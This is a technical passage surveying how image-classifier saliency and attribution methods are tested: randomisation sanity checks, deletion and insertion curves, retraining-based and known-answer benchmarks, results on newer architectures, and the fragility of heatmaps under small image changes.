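The result for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients depends on whether the measure takes account of the scores' signs. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 4 and 5, and the derivatives are 2, −1, 1 and −1 in the trained network and −1, 2, −1 and 1 in the random one. Gradient times input gives scores of 0, 0, 4 and −5 for the trained network and 0, 0, −4 and 5 for the random one. The nonzero scores change sign but keep the same absolute values. In the Inception experiment, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, while a bird's outline stayed visible in the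 heatmap through several more blocks. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, likewise found that multiplying by the input carries the picture's structure into the heatmap whatever the weights are, and that conclusions about images did not transfer directly to text.

### The edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with heatmaps from Inception v3 and found that those from Guided Backprop and its variants resembled it most. Many edges lie on the main object, so someone who expects an explanation will easily think the edge picture also highlights what the network used.

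Adebayo and colleagues used a very small network to show how edges can appear without training. The network applies one 3 by 3 filter across the image, then a ReLU, and sums the results. A pixel's derivative is then the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units. In a uniform area, all units receive the same input, so they are all active or all inactive, and every pixel gets the same derivative. Near an edge, some units can be active and others inactive, so the derivative differs from that of the surrounding pixels. Even the plain gradient traces edges in this network, including when the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar happens in deep networks, but Nie and colleagues' proof about Guided Backprop gives the idea some support.

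### Objection: the result depends on the task

Sometimes a heatmap should stay the same when the network's weights are randomised. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct heatmap for a trained network covers the digit, and a random network's heatmap may well cover it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this confounds the weight test, and that ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, may have the same effect. Because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses, they recommend comparing trained and random networks on several tasks, including artificial ones where the two heatmaps should differ.

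They built three such tasks:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. For a whole digit, Guided Backprop's map now differed clearly from the random network's.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, and trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. On the same picture, Guided Backprop highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.
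- They placed two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one of them determine the label. After training, both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient highlighted just the espresso, whereas a random network's maps covered both photographs.

Yona and Greenfeld report no similarity scores, but their example images are enough to show that Guided Backprop's maps can depend on training. Adebayo and colleagues' statement that some methods are independent of the model was therefore too strong. Guided Backprop may still not be useful for explaining errors, because the network in Yona and Greenfeld's tasks could learn to ignore the irrelevant object completely. When both objects matter, as in the choice between "cyclist" and "pedestrian", the map must also change with the class, and Guided Backprop's map hardly does.

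### Objection: much of the network survives

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) began *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* with two tests that ranked attribution methods differently. On three ImageNet classifiers, Guided Backprop did worse than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients when they randomised the weights. When they blurred the regions each method scored highest, the predicted probability fell more for Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP than for those three methods.

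Part of their explanation is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. If the network is g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g the randomised upper part, the output can't respond to a pixel that φ doesn't respond to, whatever g is. A faithful heatmap must therefore give that pixel a low score both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16 up to layer 12 and randomised the rest five times. In the LRP maps, a lake's surface and a stretch of grass stayed irrelevant, and the outline of a fish stayed prominent.

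Large activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose a unit with random weights receives input from two groups of units of equal size, and every activation in the strong group is at least ten times any activation in the weak group. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that, if the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it with a probability of at most about 3%. Regions that strongly activated the trained layers will therefore probably dominate the heatmap, whatever layers lie above them.

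ResNets also have skip connections, which add a block's input directly to its output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits still correlated strongly with their original values. The LRP heatmap also barely changed, as a faithful heatmap should when the network's output barely changes.

These arguments are strongest against tests that randomise one layer or only the upper ones. In the 2018 experiments, the full cascade randomised every layer, so no trained φ remained, yet Guided Backprop's maps still showed the same edges.

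### Objection: the measures reward noise

SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in two matching patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the covariance is never negative, the factor is smallest when σ_AB is zero, as it is for two patches of unrelated noise. Low similarity counts as success in this test, so noise gets an excellent result. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass easily. The supplement to the paper's 2022 preprint proves similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between normalised maps.

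Noise can also hide a failure. Suppose a heatmap is the sum of a fixed pattern, which doesn't depend on the weights, and noise with nine times the pattern's variance. If randomising the weights changes only the noise, the correlation between the old and new maps is 0.1, even though the pattern hasn't changed. Gradients in ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which would help explain their good results. Low similarity is therefore weak evidence that gradients are right, though they are still exact derivatives and their resemblance to noise doesn't make them wrong. Binder and colleagues advise using similarity only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. They also warn that tuning a method on this test may select a noisier one.

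Smooth maps can cause the opposite error. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer that produces its own heatmap. After randomisation, the heatmap had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original, but the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose scores are all positive and nearly equal. For example, the scores (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 despite their reversed order.

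### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two replacements for the weight test. One, the "smooth" version, randomises from the bottom layer up and averages each method's heatmaps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them. As expected, similarity rose strongly for gradient methods and hardly at all for Guided Backprop and the z+ rule. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

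Their "efficient" version doesn't compare heatmaps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores into bins, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins, and measures the relative increase after randomising every layer:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

The idea is that a random network's output carries less information, so its heatmap should be more disordered. This test needs only two heatmaps and no similarity measure. It also reversed the best-known result of 2018 by ranking Guided Backprop above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. However, a histogram doesn't record positions, so if the bright area moved from a pedestrian to a lamp post and the scores kept the same distribution, the result would be 0, as if nothing had changed.

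Hedström and colleagues also scored each test from 0 to 1 on whether its results held steady under small disturbances and changed under large ones. In all 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of methods, at least one revised test scored higher than the original, but many of the differences were small and no test scored above 0.74. Randomly generated heatmaps did not always come last in the efficient test, and no method was consistently best. Every method's heatmaps changed to some degree with the weights, so all the methods passed by a yes-or-no standard.

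Later work uses the test more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of VGG-16 and treats the result as a complementary diagnostic. *Playing the Network Backward* randomises every layer, which avoids the problem of trained lower layers, and omits SSIM in response to Binder and colleagues. It still uses rank correlation on absolute scores, but this measure ignores changes of sign, and the argument about noise applies to it too.

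### Random networks as a null hypothesis

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks need similar statistical controls. It proposes to compare each finding with what the same method finds in random networks:

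p = (1 + number of random networks with T ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

Here T measures how well an explanation fits the network it was computed from, T_obs is its value for the trained network, and B is the number of random networks. With B = 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper's own experiments are on language models. In one, simple classifiers used BERT's activations to predict whether film reviews were positive. They beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers that used the activations of 100 random copies of BERT.

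For heatmaps, the paper suggests that T could be the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of interventions. An engineer would compute a heatmap, ablate regions of the image and correlate the scores with the changes in output, then repeat this on each random network. This needs no retraining. But in a linear classifier, gradient times input exactly predicts the effect of setting any pixel to zero, whatever the weights are. T is then 1 for the trained network and for every random one, so p = 1. A perfectly faithful method would fail to reject the null hypothesis, because the test measures whether training improved the fit, not whether the fit is good.

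To explain an error, it may be more useful to test the specific claim drawn from the heatmap. Suppose 40% of the total score in a "cyclist" heatmap falls on the wheels of a parked bicycle. Spokes have many edges, so random networks might highlight them too. If 3 of 20 random networks also place at least 40% of the score on the wheels, p is 4/21, or about 0.19, and the heatmap is poor evidence that the network had learned to use wheels. The engineer would have to choose the region in advance or correct for having tried several, a step missing from the salmon study. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls random networks a low bar, since several incompatible explanations may all do better than random networks.

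### What a pass or a fail permits

Passing shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights in some way. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this the bare minimum for an explanation, and Sarpong and Commey note that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative for the task. For example, Grad-CAM passes, but it highlighted parts of images that a modified VGG-16 could not use. A small change to a method can also be enough for it to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) altered gradient times input and LRP to account for the gradients of all the logits instead of one, and both then passed. The change resembles the contrastive scores that help with errors, so it may be a real improvement, but the pass alone doesn't establish that.

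Failing a randomisation test can justify a stronger conclusion than passing one, depending on how the experimenter ran the test. If a method's signed scores barely change after every layer is randomised, on images where the trained and random networks should differ, the method is unfit to explain what that network learned. But a faithful method could also fail if the experimenter compared absolute values, randomised only the top layers or used pictures of single objects.

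Engineers can run the weight test on the image the network got wrong. If the heatmap outlines a missed pedestrian just as clearly when the weights are random, the outline is not evidence that the trained network responded to the pedestrian.

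## Tests that remove pixels or plant a known answer

A heatmap can depend on the trained weights and still put its highest scores in the wrong places. Researchers check for this by removing high-scoring pixels and seeing how the output changes, or by building a network or dataset in which they already know which parts of the image can matter.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion curves both start from a ranking of the pixels by attribution score. For a deletion curve, the experimenter replaces the top-ranked pixels a few at a time with a fill, such as black, the average colour or a blurred copy of the photograph, and records the class's probability after each step. For an insertion curve, the experimenter starts from the fill alone and restores the original pixels in the same order. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) defines each curve's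 score as the average probability over the steps, usually called the area under the curve. A good ranking gives a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Suppose a photograph has four parts, and a network's probability for "cyclist" is 0.9 for the whole picture and 0.1 for a blank one. One heatmap ranks the parts in the order wheels, frame, rider, road, and another ranks them in reverse.

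| Parts deleted or inserted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, wheels first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| Insertion, wheels first | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Deletion, road first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Insertion, road first | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

The wheels-first ranking does better on both curves. The averages repeat because inserting parts in one order produces the same images as deleting them in the reverse order. So a random ranking should get about the same score on both curves if both use the same fill.

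Schinagl and colleagues point out that the curves depend only on the order of the pixels, so they can't show whether the sizes of the scores are right. The averages also depend on the starting probability, which becomes a serious confounder with object detectors.

A bigger problem is that a photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training set. If the predicted probability drops, the network may have needed those pixels, or it may be reacting to the blacked-out areas themselves. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) identifies this as an underlying weakness of deletion and insertion tests.

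The effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking of methods. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) scored more than a dozen methods on ImageNet photographs, using the same fill for both curves. On VGG-16, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score, 0.039, and the worst insertion score, 0.098. Grad-CAM scored 0.102 on deletion and 0.453 on insertion. This is probably because Integrated Gradients scatters its high scores over many separate pixels, while Grad-CAM's form a blob. Removing scattered pixels quickly ruins a photograph, and scattered pixels on a blank background are hard to recognise, whether or not the network relied on those pixels.

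### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a way round this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image in the dataset.
2. Replace a fixed share of each image's highest-scoring pixels with a constant value.
3. Train a new network on the altered images.
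4. Measure its accuracy on altered test images.

The new network is trained on images with blanks, so the blanks themselves should no longer reduce its accuracy. If accuracy still falls, the missing pixels carried information that the network could not get from the remaining ones. On artificial data, the accuracy of retrained models held while experimenters removed the uninformative 75% of inputs, and fell once they began to remove the informative ones.

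Training new networks for each test condition takes considerable computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels of pixel removal and trained three networks for each combination, or 120 in total. It used the small photographs of CIFAR-10 because so many training runs were impractical on ImageNet.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* reports that, in ROAR tests on CIFAR-10, removing up to 70% of the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop or DeepSHAP (a relative of DeepLIFT) surprisingly did not reduce accuracy. Grad-CAM was among the best methods. The researchers suspected that its smoothness helped, and when they smoothed the maps from their own method, that method did about as well as Grad-CAM. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023)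 reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in ROAD, a related test that fills the gaps with estimated values instead of retraining. This makes sense, because a network can often guess a missing pixel from its neighbours but not a whole missing region.

Srinivas and Fleuret warn in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) that the retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. For example, if the missing pixels form the shape of a bicycle, the network can use that shape to recognize the bicycle.

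ROAR measures the accuracy of new networks trained on the altered images, not the behaviour of the network being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore treats it mainly as an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Suppose a network recognises cyclists only by their wheels, although the handlebars would serve equally well. A faithful heatmap highlights the wheels. If the experimenter removes them and retrains, the new network learns to use the handlebars and stays accurate, so the faithful heatmap scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when inputs are completely redundant, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed. ROAR also needs a whole dataset, so it can help an engineer choose a method but can't check the heatmap for one misread image.

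### Regions that cannot matter

A test with a known answer avoids both the unfamiliar images and the retraining. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele describe DiFull, a test in which parts of the input provably cannot affect the output. They arrange four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and pass each through the convolutional layers separately. Each class's logit then depends on only one photograph, so any score its heatmap assigns to the other three is wrong.

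The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, which reveals methods that highlight anything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it. Each method is graded by the share of its positive scores that falls inside the correct photograph, which is 1 for a perfect map and 0.25 for an evenly bright one.

The first study used VGG-11 and ResNet-18. The extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), added LRP and deeper networks, including VGG-19 and ResNet-152, with similar results:

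| Method | Scores on photographs that could not matter |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop | Almost none |
| LRP, in the version tested | Almost none |
| Occlusion | Almost none when applied to the pixels |
| Layer-CAM | Almost none |
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM | High scores on the second photograph of the same class |
| RISE | Noisy scores on other photographs for about half of the grids |

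Grad-CAM fails because it averages derivatives over the whole grid, which also made it highlight invisible regions in the modified VGG-16. A channel that responds to the class is active in both matching photographs, so Grad-CAM highlights both. Layer-CAM avoids this because it doesn't average. The averaging is harmless in an ordinary ResNet, but Grad-CAM fails on ResNets too in DiFull, which connects each logit to only a quarter of the grid.

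Gradient methods pass DiFull almost automatically, since a derivative through a missing connection is zero. Even Guided Backprop passes, although its maps hardly change with the class. LRP also does well, but Rao and colleagues show that rewriting a network into an equivalent one can make LRP assign relevance to pixels with no influence on the output. They call a high DiFull result necessary but not sufficient for a good method, because the test doesn't measure how a method distributes scores within the correct photograph.

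Rao and colleagues also ran a more familiar test in which an ordinary network sees the whole grid of four photographs from different classes. Gradient methods applied at the input pixels placed positive scores outside the correct photograph nearly as often as inside it, while Grad-CAM did well. But Grad-CAM usually explains only the layers after the last convolution, which is a much easier task. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input performed comparably to Grad-CAM when applied at that same layer. Comparing methods at their usual layers therefore partly measures how much of the network each one has to explain.

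*FunnyBirds* (2023) plants the known answer in the data instead of the network. It consists of 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. The generator can leave out any part, and the dataset records which pixels belong to each one. An experimenter can therefore compare the total attribution score on the beak with the change in the network's output when the same bird is generated without a beak, which leaves no hole in the image. Every species has all five parts, so removing one never turns the bird into another species.

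This gives an answer for whole parts, not for the pixels within them. Redundancy also remains a problem, because if the beak and the tail each identify the species, removing either one may change the network's output very little. Good results on clean, artificial images of birds are also only weak evidence that a method will work on real images, such as one of a pedestrian in the rain.

### High scores by another route

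Some researchers now use deletion and insertion as training goals. Schinagl and colleagues train a network to produce heatmaps that score well on both. They rank and remove whole regions during training, partly to suppress shortcuts that exploit single pixels. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Zhang and McMillan show how extreme such shortcuts can be.

One method in the study is designed to get the highest possible insertion score. For each photograph, it adjusts five nested masks, which keep from 10% to 90% of the image, to keep the predicted class's logit as high as possible. It then averages the masks into a heatmap. These heatmaps had the best insertion scores in the study. They scored 0.729 on VGG-16, where no standard method exceeded 0.487, and 0.849 on ResNet-50, where none exceeded 0.566. However, they looked like scattered fragments, and their deletion scores on ImageNet were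 worse than those of every other method.

To find out whether these images activated the same parts of the network as the original photograph, Zhang and McMillan introduced a measure called ρ:

1. Run the original photograph and switch off channels in the last feature block one at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the predicted class's probability most. Stop when the probability has fallen to half.
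2. Keep those channels off and compute the insertion score again.
3. Divide the new score by the original one to get ρ.

A ρ of 0.4 means that 40% of the insertion score remains after switching off the channels that supported the original prediction. Standard methods had ρ values of 0.339 to 0.418 on VGG-16 and 0.335 to 0.457 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.793 and 0.822 for the optimised maps. Switching off the same number of random channels on VGG-16 left every method with about 99% of its score or more, so the number of channels switched off does not explain the drop; it depends on which channels they are.

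The optimised maps were therefore getting the right output largely through other channels, an effect Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting. In a second check, they applied the method to an all-black image, targeting each class in turn. The only patterns in the result came from the mask mixing black with the fill colour, yet VGG-16 predicted the target class in 94.7% of trials and ResNet-50 in 97.1%.

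Their remedy, ClipGrad, changes the backward pass during the optimisation. Whenever an update would push a hidden activation further from its value on the original photograph, ClipGrad sets that part of the gradient to zero. A looser version only stops units that were inactive on the original photograph from becoming active. The results on VGG-16 were:

| Heatmap | Insertion | Deletion | ρ | Requested class from a black image |
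|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 | not tested |
| Optimised, no constraint | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 94.7% |
| Optimised, strict ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 | 0.1% |
| Optimised, looser ClipGrad | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.423 | 0.1% |

Both versions lost much of their insertion score but still scored higher than Grad-CAM. However, a low ρ is not enough to show that a heatmap is sound. A third version of ClipGrad had a ρ of 0.424 on VGG-16 and still produced the requested class from a black image in 95.2% of trials. On the transformer DeiT-Small, a version of ρ that removes image patches instead of channels gave 0.453 for the unconstrained maps and 0.467 for AttnLRP, so it could not identify the unconstrained maps as the ones that exploited the test. Zhang and McMillan use ρ to rank methods and set no threshold for an acceptable value.

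The least faithful maps in the study had the highest insertion score, which is a reason not to choose a method by that score alone. These results are not direct evidence against Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients, because nobody optimised those methods for insertion.

### Results on newer networks

Most of the evidence about these methods comes from convolutional networks. The benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) compared 13 methods on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs across eight networks: ResNet-50, the plain transformer ViT-B/16, and six more recent designs with other forms of attention.

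One of their tests, the Pointing Game, counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. The average rank correlation of methods between networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation. Grad-CAM hit the box on 98% of images with ResNet-50 but on 55% with EfficientViT-B2, slightly below the 61% expected from a random pixel. Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights positions differently, fell from 97% on ResNet-50 to 49% on ViT-B/16. The networks ranged from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so the design doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of size.

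The Pointing Game is also too easy. The boxes are large and usually central, and eight of the eleven methods that work on ResNet-50 scored at least 92%. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the share of each map's total score inside the object's exact outline, which averages 0.18 for a random map:

| Network | Grad-CAM, highest pixel in box | Grad-CAM, share inside outline | VarGrad, share inside outline |
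|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

On three of these networks, Grad-CAM did perfectly on the box test while placing 40% to 49% of its score outside the object. VarGrad, which measures how much gradients vary over noisy copies of the image, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks by the stricter measure. Neither measure tests faithfulness, because a network may well use the background. The same objection applies to regions that experts draw on medical scans.

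The benchmark's removal tests were less informative. Faithfulness correlation, which compares scores with the change in output when random sets of pixels are altered, gave averages between −0.072 and 0.085, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). The size of the sets may have contributed, since each contained 224 pixels, less than half a per cent of the image, and altering so few may barely have changed the output. Converting all scores to absolute values may also have contributed, because it made pixels that counted against the class look as if they supported it. The researchers limit their conclusion to this standard configuration.

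### Wafers, leaves and the choice of fill

Factories already use such networks to inspect products. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, May 2026) examined classifiers that sort defect patterns on semiconductor wafers into nine classes. It applied Grad-CAM to three networks and attention rollout to the transformer ViT-Tiny. Attention rollout multiplies attention weights from layer to layer without a backward pass.

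Grad-CAM's maps for the researchers' ResNet-18 were nearly the same for every wafer, with a blob in the upper left whatever the defect. The maps for DenseNet-121 had a blob in a different corner. Both networks classified well, but for both, the correlation between the Grad-CAM scores and the positions of defective chips was close to zero. The researchers checked the gradients and ruled out a software error. The size of the grid may be part of the explanation, because a map with four cells can show little more than which corner scored highest. At this image size, the last layer of Swin-Tiny has only 2 by 2 cells, and standard versions of the other two networks shrink images by the same factor.

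The deletion scores depended heavily on the fill. Zero stands for the empty background around a wafer, so filling with zeros removes a defect completely, while blurring may leave traces of it:

| Network and heatmap | Deletion, zero fill | Deletion, blur fill | RISE on the same network, zero fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 |
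| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 |

Attention rollout on ViT-Tiny was clearly the best of the four pairs when removed pixels were replaced with zeros, but it came third when they were replaced with blur, where Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 was best. RISE did far better than either method on all four networks, which suggests that Grad-CAM missed evidence that other methods could detect. RISE had an advantage, though, because it builds its maps by masking images much as the zero-fill test does.

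RISE lost that lead on a second dataset of photographed products. Grad-CAM had better deletion scores than RISE on all three networks where it was tested, for example 0.413 against 0.886 on ResNet-18. Attention rollout had the worst deletion score of the four pairs, 0.770, but had the best overlap with the defects people had marked. Jia and colleagues conclude that faithfulness scores apply to a combination of network, method and fill, not to a method alone.

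Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on a crop disease classifier, using 200 photographs. The deletion scores were 0.356 and 0.340, worse than the 0.225 for removing pixels in random order, but the insertion scores were 0.932 and 0.925, slightly better than the 0.902 for random order. Mandal and colleagues reason that a leaf fills most of each picture, so removing one compact region leaves enough diseased tissue for the classifier to recognize the disease. They regard insertion as the more informative test here.

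Their explanation is plausible, but the random results suggest another. With a single fill, a random order should score about the same on both curves, but the scores were 0.225 and 0.902. The two tests probably used different fills, perhaps a flat colour for deletion and blur for insertion. The same classifier kept more than 90% accuracy under all but the strongest blur, but fell to 20% under the strongest noise, which scattered flat-coloured pixels resemble. Random deletion may therefore have done well because it disrupted the network, not because it removed the right evidence.

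The 200 photographs also provide little evidence about failures, because the classifier was right on 99.5% of its test images and a typical sample of 200 would contain one error. For five of the nine misclassified test images, Mandal and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps for the true and the predicted class. Both maps fell on the same leaf, and the researchers concluded that the network used the right part of the image but confused the conditions. That may be correct, but the maps are weak evidence for it, because a map can hardly fall anywhere else when one leaf fills the picture.

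### When several tests agree

When deletion and insertion tests use the same fill, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both depend on how the network responds to the same kind of unnatural image. Agreement between tests that fill with a flat colour, blur and a realistic replacement is stronger evidence, since a network is unlikely to react to all three in the same way merely because they look strange. If a method also gives no credit to disconnected regions, an engineer can be fairly confident that its highest-scoring pixels affect the output.

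Zhang and McMillan's optimised maps show that this still doesn't establish whether the pixels affect the output through the channels behind the original prediction. It also doesn't justify trusting the method on another architecture or on images the network misclassifies. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, and the other studies mostly averaged over images that accurate networks classified correctly.

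Deletion and insertion tests can disagree even when a heatmap is correct. Deletion tests whether the network needs the highlighted pixels, and insertion tests whether they are enough. If either wheel is enough for the network to recognize a cyclist, a map that highlights only one wheel can do well on insertion and badly on deletion.

An engineer can run a smaller version of these tests on a single misread image by removing the highlighted region with at least two fills, doing the same to other regions of equal size and shape, and recording the logits of the wrong and right classes each time. If the wrong class's lead over the right class shrinks more for the highlighted region with every fill, the result supports the heatmap for that image. The wrong class's probability alone could mislead, because it can fall when a third class gains, which would not explain why the network missed the right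 answer.

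## Stability under small changes to image, network or method

An engineer who has a heatmap for one misread image may get a very different one from the next video frame, a retrained copy of the network or another attribution method. A faithful heatmap has to change when the network relies on different pixels, so the explanation is unstable only if the heatmap changes while the network still relies on the same pixels.

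A network with one ReLU shows how hard it can be to tell these cases apart. Suppose the output is the larger of two pixels, max(u, v), which a network can compute as v + ReLU(u − v). At u = 1.00 and v = 0.99, the output is 1.00, and the gradient is 1 for u and 0 for v. If the two pixels swap values, a change too small to see, the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is now 0 for u and 1 for v. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also moves all the attribution from u to v.

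### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for changes like this in real photographs. Their algorithm repeatedly nudged the pixels in whichever direction changed the heatmap most, keeping every pixel within 8 levels of its original value on a scale of 0 to 255. After 300 steps, it returned the version whose heatmap had changed most among those that still got the original label. They attacked plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that a small classifier, SqueezeNet, had labelled correctly. The heatmaps changed greatly, but the network's confidence hardly changed. For a photograph of a trailer truck, the attack moved the highest scores to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack.

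Random noise matters more than deliberate manipulation to an engineer who isn't worried about attackers. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 levels, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average. This figure exaggerates the instability, because two random sets of 1,000 pixels would overlap by only about 2%, and a bright spot that moves by one pixel counts as a complete miss. The overall shape of the heatmaps changed little under random noise, so engineers should mainly distrust the pixel-level detail.

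Explanations that trace a prediction to the training data can also be unstable. Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected a prediction. After an attack of the same size, an average of only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five.

An attacker can also choose the new heatmap in advance. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered a photograph of a dog until its heatmap matched that of a cat, and another until its heatmap spelled out a sentence saying that the explanation was manipulated. They minimised

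‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where x′ is the altered photograph, h its heatmap, hᵗ the target heatmap and g the network's output. The first term brings the heatmap closer to the target, and the second keeps the output where it was. They ran the attack on VGG-16 with 100 images for each of six methods: plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop, PatternAttribution and LRP with the z+ rule. Every image kept its label, and the output typically moved by about 0.001. The z+ rule and Guided Backprop hardly respond to the class being explained, so it is striking that invisible changes to the image could still redraw their heatmaps.

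### Curvature

All the images that give a network the same output form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface. If the surface is nearly flat, the gradient points the same way at neighbouring images. If it bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient without changing the output. Dombrowski and colleagues proved, for networks with smooth activation functions, that

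‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, q)

where n is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the sharpest curvature nearby, and d is the distance between images p and q along the surface. In a ReLU network the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. The images for which max(u, v) = 1 form two straight edges with a corner at (1, 1), and swapping the two pixels moves the image around that corner.

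The large number of pixels in an image adds to the instability. Ghorbani and colleagues consider an output g(w·x) that depends on one weighted sum of the inputs. A colour photograph has 150,528 input values, so if the weights are equal in size and the weight vector has length 1, each weight is about 1/388. Randomly increasing or decreasing every input by a small amount ε typically moves the weighted sum by about ε. Changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by about 388ε, which can greatly alter the slope of g. In this simple case, all the attribution scores change by the same factor, so the heatmap's pattern stays the same. A deep network combines many such functions, and when their slopes change by different factors, the pattern can change.

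### Is the explanation unstable, or the network?

Ghorbani and colleagues consider the network fragile, not the attribution methods. A gradient correctly measures sensitivity to tiny changes both before and after the attack. Nielsen and colleagues want a heatmap that ignores harmless changes to the image but changes when an attack alters the network's decision.

Both positions make sense because they concern changes of different sizes. In the max(u, v) example, the gradient correctly shows that only u matters for tiny changes to the first image and only v for tiny changes to the second. But setting either pixel to zero lowers the output by at most 0.01 in both images, because the other pixel then determines the output. For an engineer who wants to know the effect of losing a pixel or region, the heatmap is unstable even though the gradient is exact, because the heatmap changes between the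 images while that effect stays nearly the same.

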